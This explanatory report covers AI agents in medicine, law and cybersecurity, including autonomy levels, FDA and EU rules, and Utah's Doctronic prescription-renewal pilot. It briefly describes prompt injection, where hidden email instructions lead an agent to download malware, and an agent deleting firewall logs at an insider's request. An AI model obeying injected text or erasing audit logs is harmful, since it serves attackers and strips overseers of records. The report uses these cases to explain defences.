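# AI agents in medicine, law and cybersecurity, and the safety requirements they face

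## What an agent is and how the three professions limit error

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a patient records system, a court's electronic filing service or the controls of a computer network. Most agents today run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Agents now renew prescriptions, research and draft court filings, and find and fix security flaws. A mistake in any of these jobs can do serious damage. Medicine, law and cybersecurity each had ways of limiting error long before agents were in use. These methods differ considerably, as do the safety requirements that people in each field now want agents to meet.

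### The loop

In *The Rise of AI Agents*, a study for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, Wong and Saade (2025) found no universally adopted definition of an agent, but the definitions they collected all mention pursuing goals without constant human direction. Most descriptions include a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings (a message, a patient's chart, a log of network traffic), plans what to do next, acts through a tool, and remembers the result for the next round. Wong and Saade name the parts perception, reasoning, action and memory. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, use planning, action, reflection and memory, where reflection means checking how the earlier steps turned out. Ardic (2026) regards memory as useful but not essential in every clinical agent. He also classes human oversight as a safeguard for clinical use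 rather than a capability of the agent, so a hospital that wants a supervisor in the loop has to arrange for one.

A model that only answers questions stops after one turn. A doctor can ask it which blood thinner suits a patient, but nothing happens until the doctor acts on the answer. Dinc and Ardic contrast this with an agent whose task is to "optimize anticoagulation for this patient". Such an agent can retrieve the guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule. This work used to require several systems or a person going through the steps by hand.

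In medicine, an agent can handle a prescription renewal. When a patient asks for more of a blood pressure drug, the agent reads the request and the chart, works out what it needs to know (the dose, the last kidney test, any new medicine that might interact) and looks it up. It then sends the renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a clinician. In law, an agent can prepare a court brief. It searches a database of past decisions, drafts the argument, checks the quotations and prepares the document for filing. In cybersecurity, an agent can help defend a network. If a laptop starts contacting an unfamiliar server at three in the morning, the agent gathers the evidence and isolates the laptop, cutting it off from the rest of the network but leaving it running so that investigators can examine it.

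### Five levels of authority

How much of this work an agent may do alone is a separate question from how well it does it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes a five-level scale of autonomy, from A0 to A4. The scale was written for clinical software, but it also applies to court filings and networks with little adjustment.

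| Level | Prescription renewal | Court brief | Suspect computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Shows refill history and recent blood tests | Finds decisions on a point of law | Lists unusual logins |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends renewal or refusal | Recommends an argument | Recommends isolation |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order; a clinician approves it | Prepares the filing; a lawyer approves it | Prepares the command; an analyst approves it |
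| A3: bounded delegated action | Sends renewals that meet set conditions | Files routine papers that meet set conditions | Isolates machines that meet set conditions |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts drugs and doses over months | Runs the case and revises strategy after each ruling | Runs the defence and revises its response as the attack unfolds |

At A2, unlike A1, the system prepares things that can take effect, such as an order ready to send. Before release, a person must give explicit and informed authorisation for that particular case, which is called case-by-case approval here. At A3 this approval is no longer required. People instead decide in advance about a whole class of cases, such as which drugs, patients or machines are covered. What the agent does within those limits is called delegated action.

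The step from A2 to A3 is the decisive one on the scale. At A2, a wrong order reaches the patient only if the agent errs and the clinician misses the error. At A3, the agent's error is enough, so limits set in advance and monitoring afterwards have to replace the clinician's approval. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, which numbers its levels differently, also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the wider field, similarly treats drafting hospital orders for a clinician to approve and placing them autonomously as different degrees of agency.

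Liu and Liu assign a level to one task and one action at a time, within a particular workflow, so a single product can sit at several levels at once. A renewal agent that sends the order itself is at A3. Penultimate's newsletter article *Who is responsible when the software acts* credits the company Doctronic with taking responsibility for a bounded act of this kind in its Utah pilot. The court brief is at A2 as long as a lawyer reads and approves it before filing. Isolation is at A2 if an analyst has to press the button, and at A3 if the agent cuts the connection first and tells the analyst afterwards.

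The scale measures authority, which is only part of what makes a system dangerous. An agent at A3 that tidies appointment reminders may do less harm than a tool at A1 that gives wrong advice on chemotherapy. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* therefore rates autonomy and consequence separately, with the strictest checks where both are high. Its example is two tools with equal autonomy, one of which writes internal administrative summaries while the other explains a trial to people deciding whether to take part. Liu and Liu regard moving up the scale as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some work. Their worked examples illustrate how to classify a system but do not establish that delegated action is safe. It is also not yet known whether independent assessors would assign the same system to the same level.

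### How errors look, and how checks fail

Two percentages describe how well a system tells dangerous cases from harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of real cases, such as diseases or attacks, that it detects. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. If 100 laptops on a network carry malicious software and an agent flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90 percent. If it leaves alone 990 of 1,000 clean laptops, its specificity is 99 percent. For a given system, designers can usually raise one by letting the other fall. An agent that isolates machines on weak evidence catches more intruders but also interrupts more legitimate users, such as employees working late.

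Neither figure measures how bad an error is. A renewal agent makes one error whether it sends a healthy patient for a needless blood test or renews a drug for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Severity has to be considered separately, and people can reasonably disagree about how to weigh it.

Agents' tasks are also long, which gives errors more chances to occur. If a task has ten independent steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 90 percent of the time. Dinc and Ardic therefore want evaluators to score the whole workflow. In their example, an agent that reaches the correct diagnosis but doesn't order the confirming test or inform the clinician has failed. They would also record a violation when an agent orders a scan outside its authority, even if the scan was medically appropriate.

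The obvious protection against all this is a person who checks, but automation bias can weaken it. This bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement, or a check, would have shown it wrong. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A doctor who has approved two hundred sound renewals in a row has less reason to open the chart for the next one, and a better agent makes it more tempting to skip the check. The doctor's approval still formally puts the agent at A2, but it adds little if the doctor has stopped looking. This is presumably why Liu and Liu require authorisation to be informed as well as explicit.

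Prompt injection is a different kind of failure because somebody causes it on purpose. An outsider places text in material that an agent reads, and the text makes the agent follow the outsider's instructions. It might be in an email, a web page, a referral letter or an exhibit from the opposing side. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that monitors incoming email. An attacker hides instructions in a phishing message, and the agent downloads malicious software.

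Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely learned to prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that language models do not inherently distinguish between the two. Developers use filters and special training to try to impose the distinction from outside. The post also warns that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated as SQL injection can be, as Computer Weekly reported in December 2025 in *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. An error rate measured on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will err when someone writes its inputs to cause errors.

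### Three inherited ways of limiting error

Medicine relies heavily on product approval. Drug manufacturers and the makers of many medical devices must present evidence to a regulator before sale. The same expectation now extends to agents. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the American Medical Association's framework of October 2026 rests on the principle that agents performing clinical functions must be supported by evidence and continue to perform well. But approval assumes a fairly stable product. Dinc and Ardic point out that current device rules address static algorithms that produce discrete outputs, whereas an agent starts chains of actions and changes course based on what it finds. It is still an open question whether regulators should validate such an agent as a complete system or test its components separately.

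Law relies on the personal responsibility of licensed professionals. Lawyers in the United States need a licence to practise and answer to the court for what they sign, but they do not need a regulator's approval for their research software. If a lawyer files a fabricated citation (an AI-generated reference to a case, quotation or holding that does not exist), this approach treats the error as the lawyer's, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for it. The rule has the advantage of working for any tool, including new ones. But it prevents errors only if the lawyer has the time and skill to find them, and punishing the lawyer afterwards does not restore the client's case.

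Cybersecurity restricts what a system can access. Security engineers expect that some component will eventually fail or come under an attacker's control, and they try to limit the damage when it does. Their main rule is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. An agent without access to the logs could not have deleted them, however persuasive the request.

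In practice every field mixes the methods. In medicine, Dinc and Ardic leave ultimate responsibility with licensed clinicians and also want hard limits on what an agent can do. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, also combines limits on an agent's reach with a named professional's responsibility. He proposes that security teams grant authority one kind of action at a time and record, for each workflow, the level of autonomy, the person responsible and the date the authority expires.

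### Why the fields differ

The professions use different methods because their errors affect different people and develop differently afterwards. Liu and Liu (2026) offer a useful way to compare them in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, although they discuss AI that acts physically on patients, for instance by repositioning them in bed. They consider competence necessary, but would base the AI's authority on whether people can detect a credible failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and on whether its consequences stay within bounds. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an online text on clinical agents, emphasises the delay between an action and its discovery. When an agent submits a faulty request for an insurer's authorisation, the error enters another organisation's system before anyone looks.

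In medicine, the patient bears the harm and usually had no say in choosing the software. An allergic reaction may appear within minutes, but the harm from a dose slightly too high for ageing kidneys can go unnoticed for months. A clinician can stop the drug but may not be able to undo the injury. Deliberate attacks are less of a daily concern than in network defence, though a patient who wants opioids has a motive to mislead an agent that renews prescriptions.

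A bad brief harms the client first, and it wastes the time of the judge and the other side. The opposing lawyer is unusually likely to expose it, having every reason to look up the citations. An adversary in law mostly attacks the finished work, and so serves as a check on it. Lawyers can often correct or withdraw a filing, but they cannot always recover a missed deadline, and a correction is of little use to a client whom the government has already deported.

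An agent can make two very different errors with a suspect computer. If the agent isolates a clean laptop, the owner complains and an analyst reconnects it. If the agent leaves an intruder alone, the theft may go unnoticed for months, the victims may include customers who have never heard of the agent, and nobody can retrieve the stolen data. This difference is a good reason to let an agent isolate at least ordinary laptops without asking first, but a much weaker one when the machine runs the monitors on a hospital ward. The intruder also watches how the defence responds and changes tactics.

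These differences do not settle how autonomously an agent should work, even within one field. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies under which AI should serve as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, had already argued for letting AI act alone on a defined subset of patients while it supports clinicians with the others. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing rules do not clearly define how human oversight should scale with autonomy, or what level of review remains meaningful. Views in all three professions differ on what must be true before an agent may act without a person approving each case.

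## Medicine: the case for proof before use

The established view in medicine is that an agent should be shown to work before it acts on patients. The argument is strongest at level A3, where evidence of the agent's accuracy has to replace a clinician's approval. Few patients can check the agent themselves, because few can tell a right dose from a wrong one. A faulty agent also repeats its mistake in every clinic that uses it, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients. Some injuries take months to appear, so a regulator who waits for reports of harm will often learn of it too late.

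Testing before use also forces everyone to agree on a passing mark before they see the results. A company that chooses the mark afterwards can usually pick one that its product has already met.

### The precedent: an eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels in the retina. It was the first device the agency had authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in twelve months.

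*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind this decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a few hours of training, because similar staff would use the product. The developers froze the software before the trial began. Experts at an independent reading centre established the correct answers by grading more detailed photographs and scans of the same eyes.

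The investigators had set the passing marks in advance at 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software caught 173 of them and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 and referred 65 for an examination they didn't need. After adjusting for having deliberately recruited some higher-risk patients, the investigators reported a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent, both above the passing marks. But the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be slightly below 85.

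This is good evidence that the software detects the disease in the clinics where people use it. The trial did not measure whether fewer patients went blind, which also depends on whether patients keep their appointments with the specialist. IDx-DR also had a much easier test to pass than an agent would. It answers one question about one kind of picture, and a specialist examines everyone it refers. An agent that manages a patient's drugs has to handle whatever the patient writes and whatever the records contain.

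### Which software needs the FDA's permission

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, a program that only transcribes clinical notes would probably fall outside FDA oversight, but that changes if it starts to generate diagnostic content.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, and it applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. The FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly in its 2022 guidance, under which software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation rather than a list of options generally counted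 as a device.

The agency relaxed this in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, presented the change as part of a wider effort to remove regulation that slowed useful products. There is also a clinical reason for the change, because a developer who has to offer a list must pad it with worse treatments when guidelines support only one.

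The best objection is the FDA's own 2022 warning that a single answer makes automation bias more likely. A doctor has to choose between three options but can simply accept one. The exemption's protection depends on professionals reviewing the basis for the advice, so it is weaker if the format discourages them from doing so.

The relaxed rule applies to only some agents. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that the FDA still asks whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it. The rule therefore covers advice at level A1, but not an agent that sends prescriptions itself or tells patients directly how to change their treatment.

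### Examining an agent as medicine examines doctors

No trial could cover every conversation an agent might have with a patient, but medical schools don't test doctors on every case either. They examine a sample of knowledge and skill, and new doctors then practise under supervision. Several authors have proposed treating clinical AI the same way. In *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, Blumenthal and Patel (2024) suggested regulating generative AI in medicine more like a clinician than a device, with examinations, supervised practice and continuing assessment. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel set out a licensing framework in *JAMA* in 2026. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it.

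Freyer and colleagues argued in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) that existing medical device rules suit products with a narrow purpose that the maker fixes before sale, and that agents will need adapted rules.

The comparison with doctors has a weakness. Examiners can sample a few skills because they know a lot about the people who sit the examination. Someone who can interpret a difficult heart tracing can almost certainly read a date correctly. Language models have a less predictable mix of strengths and weaknesses, so a high score on hard questions is weaker evidence that they can answer easy ones. Licensing boards also license one doctor at a time, while a licence for a widely used model would cover the equivalent of thousands of doctors who all share the same faults.

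The FDA took up part of the idea on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. In it, the FDA says it is not proposing any policy change and leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. The fullest public account of the contents is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites Freyer and colleagues, the *JAMA* framework and a 2026 article by Patel and Blumenthal as sources for its approach.

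### Two axes of risk

The FDA would judge each function of a product by how independently it acts and how much harm would follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously.

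A risk score for a future heart attack is information, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs an action, even if it adds "talk to your doctor." Among functions that act, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than treating a stroke with clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause fatal bleeding. Advice can also be high-risk. Innolitics mentions advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care and on how to adjust basal insulin, the long-acting background dose.

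This resembles the separation of autonomy from consequence in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, but the FDA adds three complications that matter for agents. A conversation can drift from general information towards instructions, so the agency would assess realistic conversations as a whole. It is considering a higher rating for functions that patients use, because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong output. It would also count errors in both directions when a system decides who needs urgent care, because sending everybody to hospital fills the emergency department with people who don't need to be there.

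### Ten things to test

A product's position on the two axes would determine how much evidence its maker must produce. The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the product through many standard cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the product's purpose and risk.

| Area | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
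| Safety | Recognising danger | Late escalation, false reassurance, needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Yielding to prompt injection or emotional manipulation; drifting off task; refusing too much |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Errors on guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
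| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Wrong doses for weight or kidney function; wrong units; accepting implausible readings |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Unclear or coercive language; encouraging automation bias |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Different answers when testers repeat, reword or reorder the input |
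| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Worse results for some populations, dialects, accents or levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Agentic competence | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible acts without a human checkpoint |

The last element would apply only to agents. The agent that renews prescriptions, for example, has to plan its steps inside what Innolitics calls the safety envelope, so it shouldn't change doses. It also has to notice when a tool has failed. If the connection to the allergy records breaks and the agent receives an empty list, it must not conclude that the patient has no allergies. Finally, it has to stop and wait for a person before doing anything irreversible. That requirement would keep some acts at A2 even in a product that otherwise works at A3.

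Only one of the ten elements specifically covers the work that distinguishes an agent from a chatbot, though the others also bear on agents, especially resistance to prompt injection. The FDA seems aware that this coverage is limited. It asks separately whether autonomous multi-step action, the use of external tools and fewer opportunities for human review call for further evaluation or oversight.

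The FDA would have manufacturers test the finished product as they intend to deploy it. A good score for the underlying language model would not be enough, because the prompts, safeguards and user interface also affect what the product does. Manufacturers would set their methods and passing marks in advance, as the IDx-DR investigators did, and use graders independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. A grader may be a language model, which would also be expected to be independent. Public test questions are also a problem because they may have been part of a model's training data. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA is asking whether qualified third parties could keep test data confidential.

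### From test cases to patients

The FDA accepts that benchmarking may not fully establish how a product will perform in clinical use, so it describes a second stage, clinical confirmation. This can take five forms, listed here in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the product works through real past cases. A renewal agent might receive last year's requests, and the testers would examine what it would have done.
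2. In a shadow deployment, it runs in a working clinic, but nobody acts on its outputs.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, qualified clinicians judge its performance on real cases, either knowing or not knowing which outputs came from the product.
5. In a prospective study, researchers follow patients whose care involves the product, sometimes in a randomised trial.

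The FDA does not expect a prospective study in every case. This is the proposal's largest departure from IDx-DR, and it matters a great deal which products are exempt. A shadow deployment can show that an agent would have sent a bad prescription, but not how patients respond to its messages or whether pharmacists catch its errors, because nothing the agent does reaches them. The case for a prospective study is strong for an agent at A3 with severe possible consequences.

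The agency has not settled how large these studies should be or what the product has to match. Possible comparators include a panel of clinicians, a median clinician and the care patients would get without the product.

### Less proof before release, more monitoring after it

The most contested idea in the discussion paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before release if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and checking whether performance worsens as patients, data or the underlying model change.

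Innolitics strongly favours this exchange and has argued for it publicly since 2024. In its view, a study before release tests one version of the product in one population, months before launch, while monitoring after release can reveal failures that nobody predicted. It also points out that early studies can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything.

The statistical part of this argument is sound. If a trial with 900 patients finds no case of some serious error, the researchers can be 95 percent confident only that the error affects fewer than about 1 patient in 300. The trial could easily miss an error that affects 1 in 1,000, which would still injure many people once a million patients used the product.

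But monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients, and it may find them slowly. If an agent renews 2,000 prescriptions a week and makes a serious error in 1 percent of them, it makes 20 serious errors a week. Clinicians who review a random 20 renewals each week have about an 18 percent chance of seeing one. On average, the first error turns up in their sample after five or six weeks, by which time the agent has made more than a hundred. A trial of ordinary size could detect a 1 percent error rate before release. It therefore makes sense to leave rare failures to monitoring, but not failures that a manufacturer could have found earlier.

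It is also uncertain whether the FDA would go through with the exchange. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, notes that earlier guidance allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps in the evidence. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She adds that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

Whatever the agency decides, generative products need some monitoring because they change. IDx-DR's developers could freeze their software, but a manufacturer that builds on another company's language model may find that the other company has updated it. The FDA is considering plans in which a manufacturer describes expected changes in advance and how it will test them, so that each change does not need a new application. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* explains why retesting conversation is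 expensive. Researchers can test a new version of an image reader on the same images as before, but if a new version of a conversational product replies differently, patients will reply differently too, and the old transcripts are no longer an adequate test.

### Reactions to the discussion paper

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument supports proof before use, because a clinic lacks the test data and model access that a serious evaluation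 would need.

Business groups worry more about the burden of badly drawn rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that different reviewers would classify a product the same way. The Chamber also warns against sharp boundaries. If a small difference in classification brings a much heavier burden, companies will design products to stay in the less burdensome category.

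The Chamber objects to rating a function as riskier merely because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. This is a fair defence of the first tool but not of the second, which agents that act for patients will mostly resemble. The Chamber would also replace the word "competency" with tests of specific tasks, because a certificate of competence might suggest a general, human-like ability. This objection deserves more weight, because a product's success at renewing blood pressure drugs is evidence only that it can do that task, and a licence modelled on a doctor's could encourage people to trust it with much more.

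Lenz sees a more basic gap in that the FDA describes many ways to measure a product but does not explain how a manufacturer should set the passing marks when acceptable outputs vary so much. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from another law firm, Covington, finds no indication of how much evidence each region of the risk grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing legal classes for devices. Covington also thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, but the key guidance followed only years later, and in the meantime the agency made policy largely through individual decisions on products.

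### What UpDoc's clearance covered

In one such decision, on 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc that uses a language model. The clearance came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The IDx-DR trial answered a different question, and a 510(k) does not always require a new clinical trial.

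Innolitics describes the cleared product as a conversational interface to a deterministic protocol, used under a clinician's supervision. The protocol is a set of fixed rules that always gives the same result for the same input. The language model handles the conversation and the rules determine the clinical decision, so the clearance is not approval of an AI doctor, though people could easily mistake it for that. A manufacturer can test the rules exhaustively, which nobody can do with a language model.

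An earlier trial of insulin treatment shows how well a conversational assistant can work when it follows a fixed protocol. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Nayak et al., 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to a voice assistant or standard care for eight weeks. The assistant asked patients about their blood sugar and told them their next dose, following their clinician's instructions. Patients with the assistant reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days, the length of the trial, for those receiving standard care. With only 16 patients in each group, the trial could show a large benefit but had almost no chance of revealing an uncommon harm.

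The language model still poses some risk under the protocol. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 180 and the model records 118, the rules will calculate the wrong dose. But testers can measure this kind of error, and the rules can limit how much a dose changes in one step. UpDoc is therefore a useful precedent for agents that follow a fixed protocol, but it offers much less support for agents that decide on treatment themselves.

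The US government is already funding work on that more ambitious kind. In January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a federal research funder, announced ADVOCATE, a programme to develop agents that care for people with cardiovascular disease around the clock. The goal is an agent authorised by the FDA, which has not yet designed the examination the agent would have to pass. The programme also includes a supervisory agent to monitor the clinical ones. The FDA raises the possibility of such a supervisor in its discussion paper and asks how to evaluate one.

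Utah has taken a different route by allowing an agent to renew prescriptions for real patients in a supervised state pilot.

### The European rules

The European Union also requires proof before sale, under two overlapping laws. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, has applied since May 2021. It normally places software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation known as a notified body must assess products in these classes before they go on sale. Autonomous products can pass this assessment. For example, in 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality.

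The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Manufacturers of such products must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The Act requires that people be able to understand, override and stop the system, but not that they approve each case, so it does not rule out delegated action.

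These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. A month later it proposed that most of the high-risk requirements should not apply directly to medical devices, and that device law should regulate their AI instead. The postponement does not affect the Medical Device Regulation, so a clinical agent that counts as a device in class IIa or above still needs a notified body's certificate before anyone can sell it in the EU.

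## Medicine: the case for supervised trials on real patients

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI agent whose maker had published no data on renewals. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a company that also sells video visits with doctors. It operates in a regulatory sandbox, where a state suspends specific rules for a limited time so that a company can try a product under supervision. Defenders of the arrangement agree that agents need evidence, but they think some of it can come only from real use and that the present system is already harming patients.

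### Why start before the proof is complete

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, includes Doctronic's proposal to the state. The proposal begins with the shortage of doctors. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of their area, and some rural counties have none. Patients there may travel a long way just to renew a prescription for a drug they have taken for years.

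Patients who don't get that appointment may stop taking the drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state agency that runs the sandbox, cites an estimate that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. An agent could prevent only some of these deaths, because people also miss medication when they forget it, dislike the side effects or can't pay. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of missed medication to "friction" in getting a prescription, but he counts unaffordable drugs as friction too. Even so, delay can be dangerous, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner can have a stroke.

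The office's best argument is that doctors and pharmacists already renew prescriptions on very little information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests after only a brief look at recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met and whose records they usually can't see. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. If the state required the agent to have a full medical record, it would hold the agent to a standard that several human services don't meet.

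The office acknowledges that this comparison has limits. A doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Old records also matter most in long-term illness, because the doctor needs to know whether the patient's kidney function or blood pressure has changed. The office also acknowledges that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians check each renewal. The agent may well be no worse than the service people get now, but there is too little data to confirm it.

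Some things are also hard to learn in advance, such as who will choose to use the service, which researchers can't find out by hiring actors to play patients. A sandbox lets the state find out while keeping the power to stop the trial. Doctronic must report every month, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman in a rural county has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She opens Doctronic's website, which tells her that she is dealing with an AI and that she can complain to the state. Under the agreement, her renewal then goes through these steps:

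1. An outside identity service confirms who she is. This also stops people from opening several accounts to collect the same drug twice.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the name, drug and dose, and stops if it can't match the name to hers.
3. The agent queries Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes her to a clinician licensed in Utah.
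4. It asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about her other medicines, recent changes in her health and any blood tests she should have had.
5. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal is appropriate, the agent approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not change the dose or start a new drug.
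6. If her case falls outside the guidelines, or her answers conflict or suggest a complication, a doctor decides instead.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The patient can renew only a limited number of times before she has to see a clinician, in person or by video.

The first three steps protect well against fraud and clerical error, but the clinical judgement depends mostly on the fourth, where the information comes from the patient. If the agent asks about her last kidney test, she may say it was fine because nobody rang her about it. Surescripts can show that she collected her pills, but not that a hospital doctor later told her to stop taking them. Drug Topics (2026) reports a related objection from the pharmacy side, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of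 someone renewing lisinopril and the agent can't.

### When a doctor checks, and when that stops

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. In phase one, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This is case-by-case approval, or level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. In phase two, the agent sends renewals itself, and doctors review all of them afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. In phase three, doctors review a sample of 5 to 10 percent each month. The decisive change is the agent's move to A3 at the start of phase two, because a doctor who finds a mistake after that has to reach a patient who may already have taken the drug.

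The signed agreement is a better authority on phase two than Fierce Healthcare, which describes that phase as a check on 10 percent of cases. Like the agreement, the state's April 2026 letter to the medical board described clinician review soon after each prescription.

Accounts also differ on when phase one ends. The agreement as signed set the limit at the first 250 patients in total, but the state later changed this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. This is an improvement, because under the old rule 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure pills and antihistamines could have allowed the agent to renew blood thinners on its own. But 250 cases per group are still too few to reveal a rare error.

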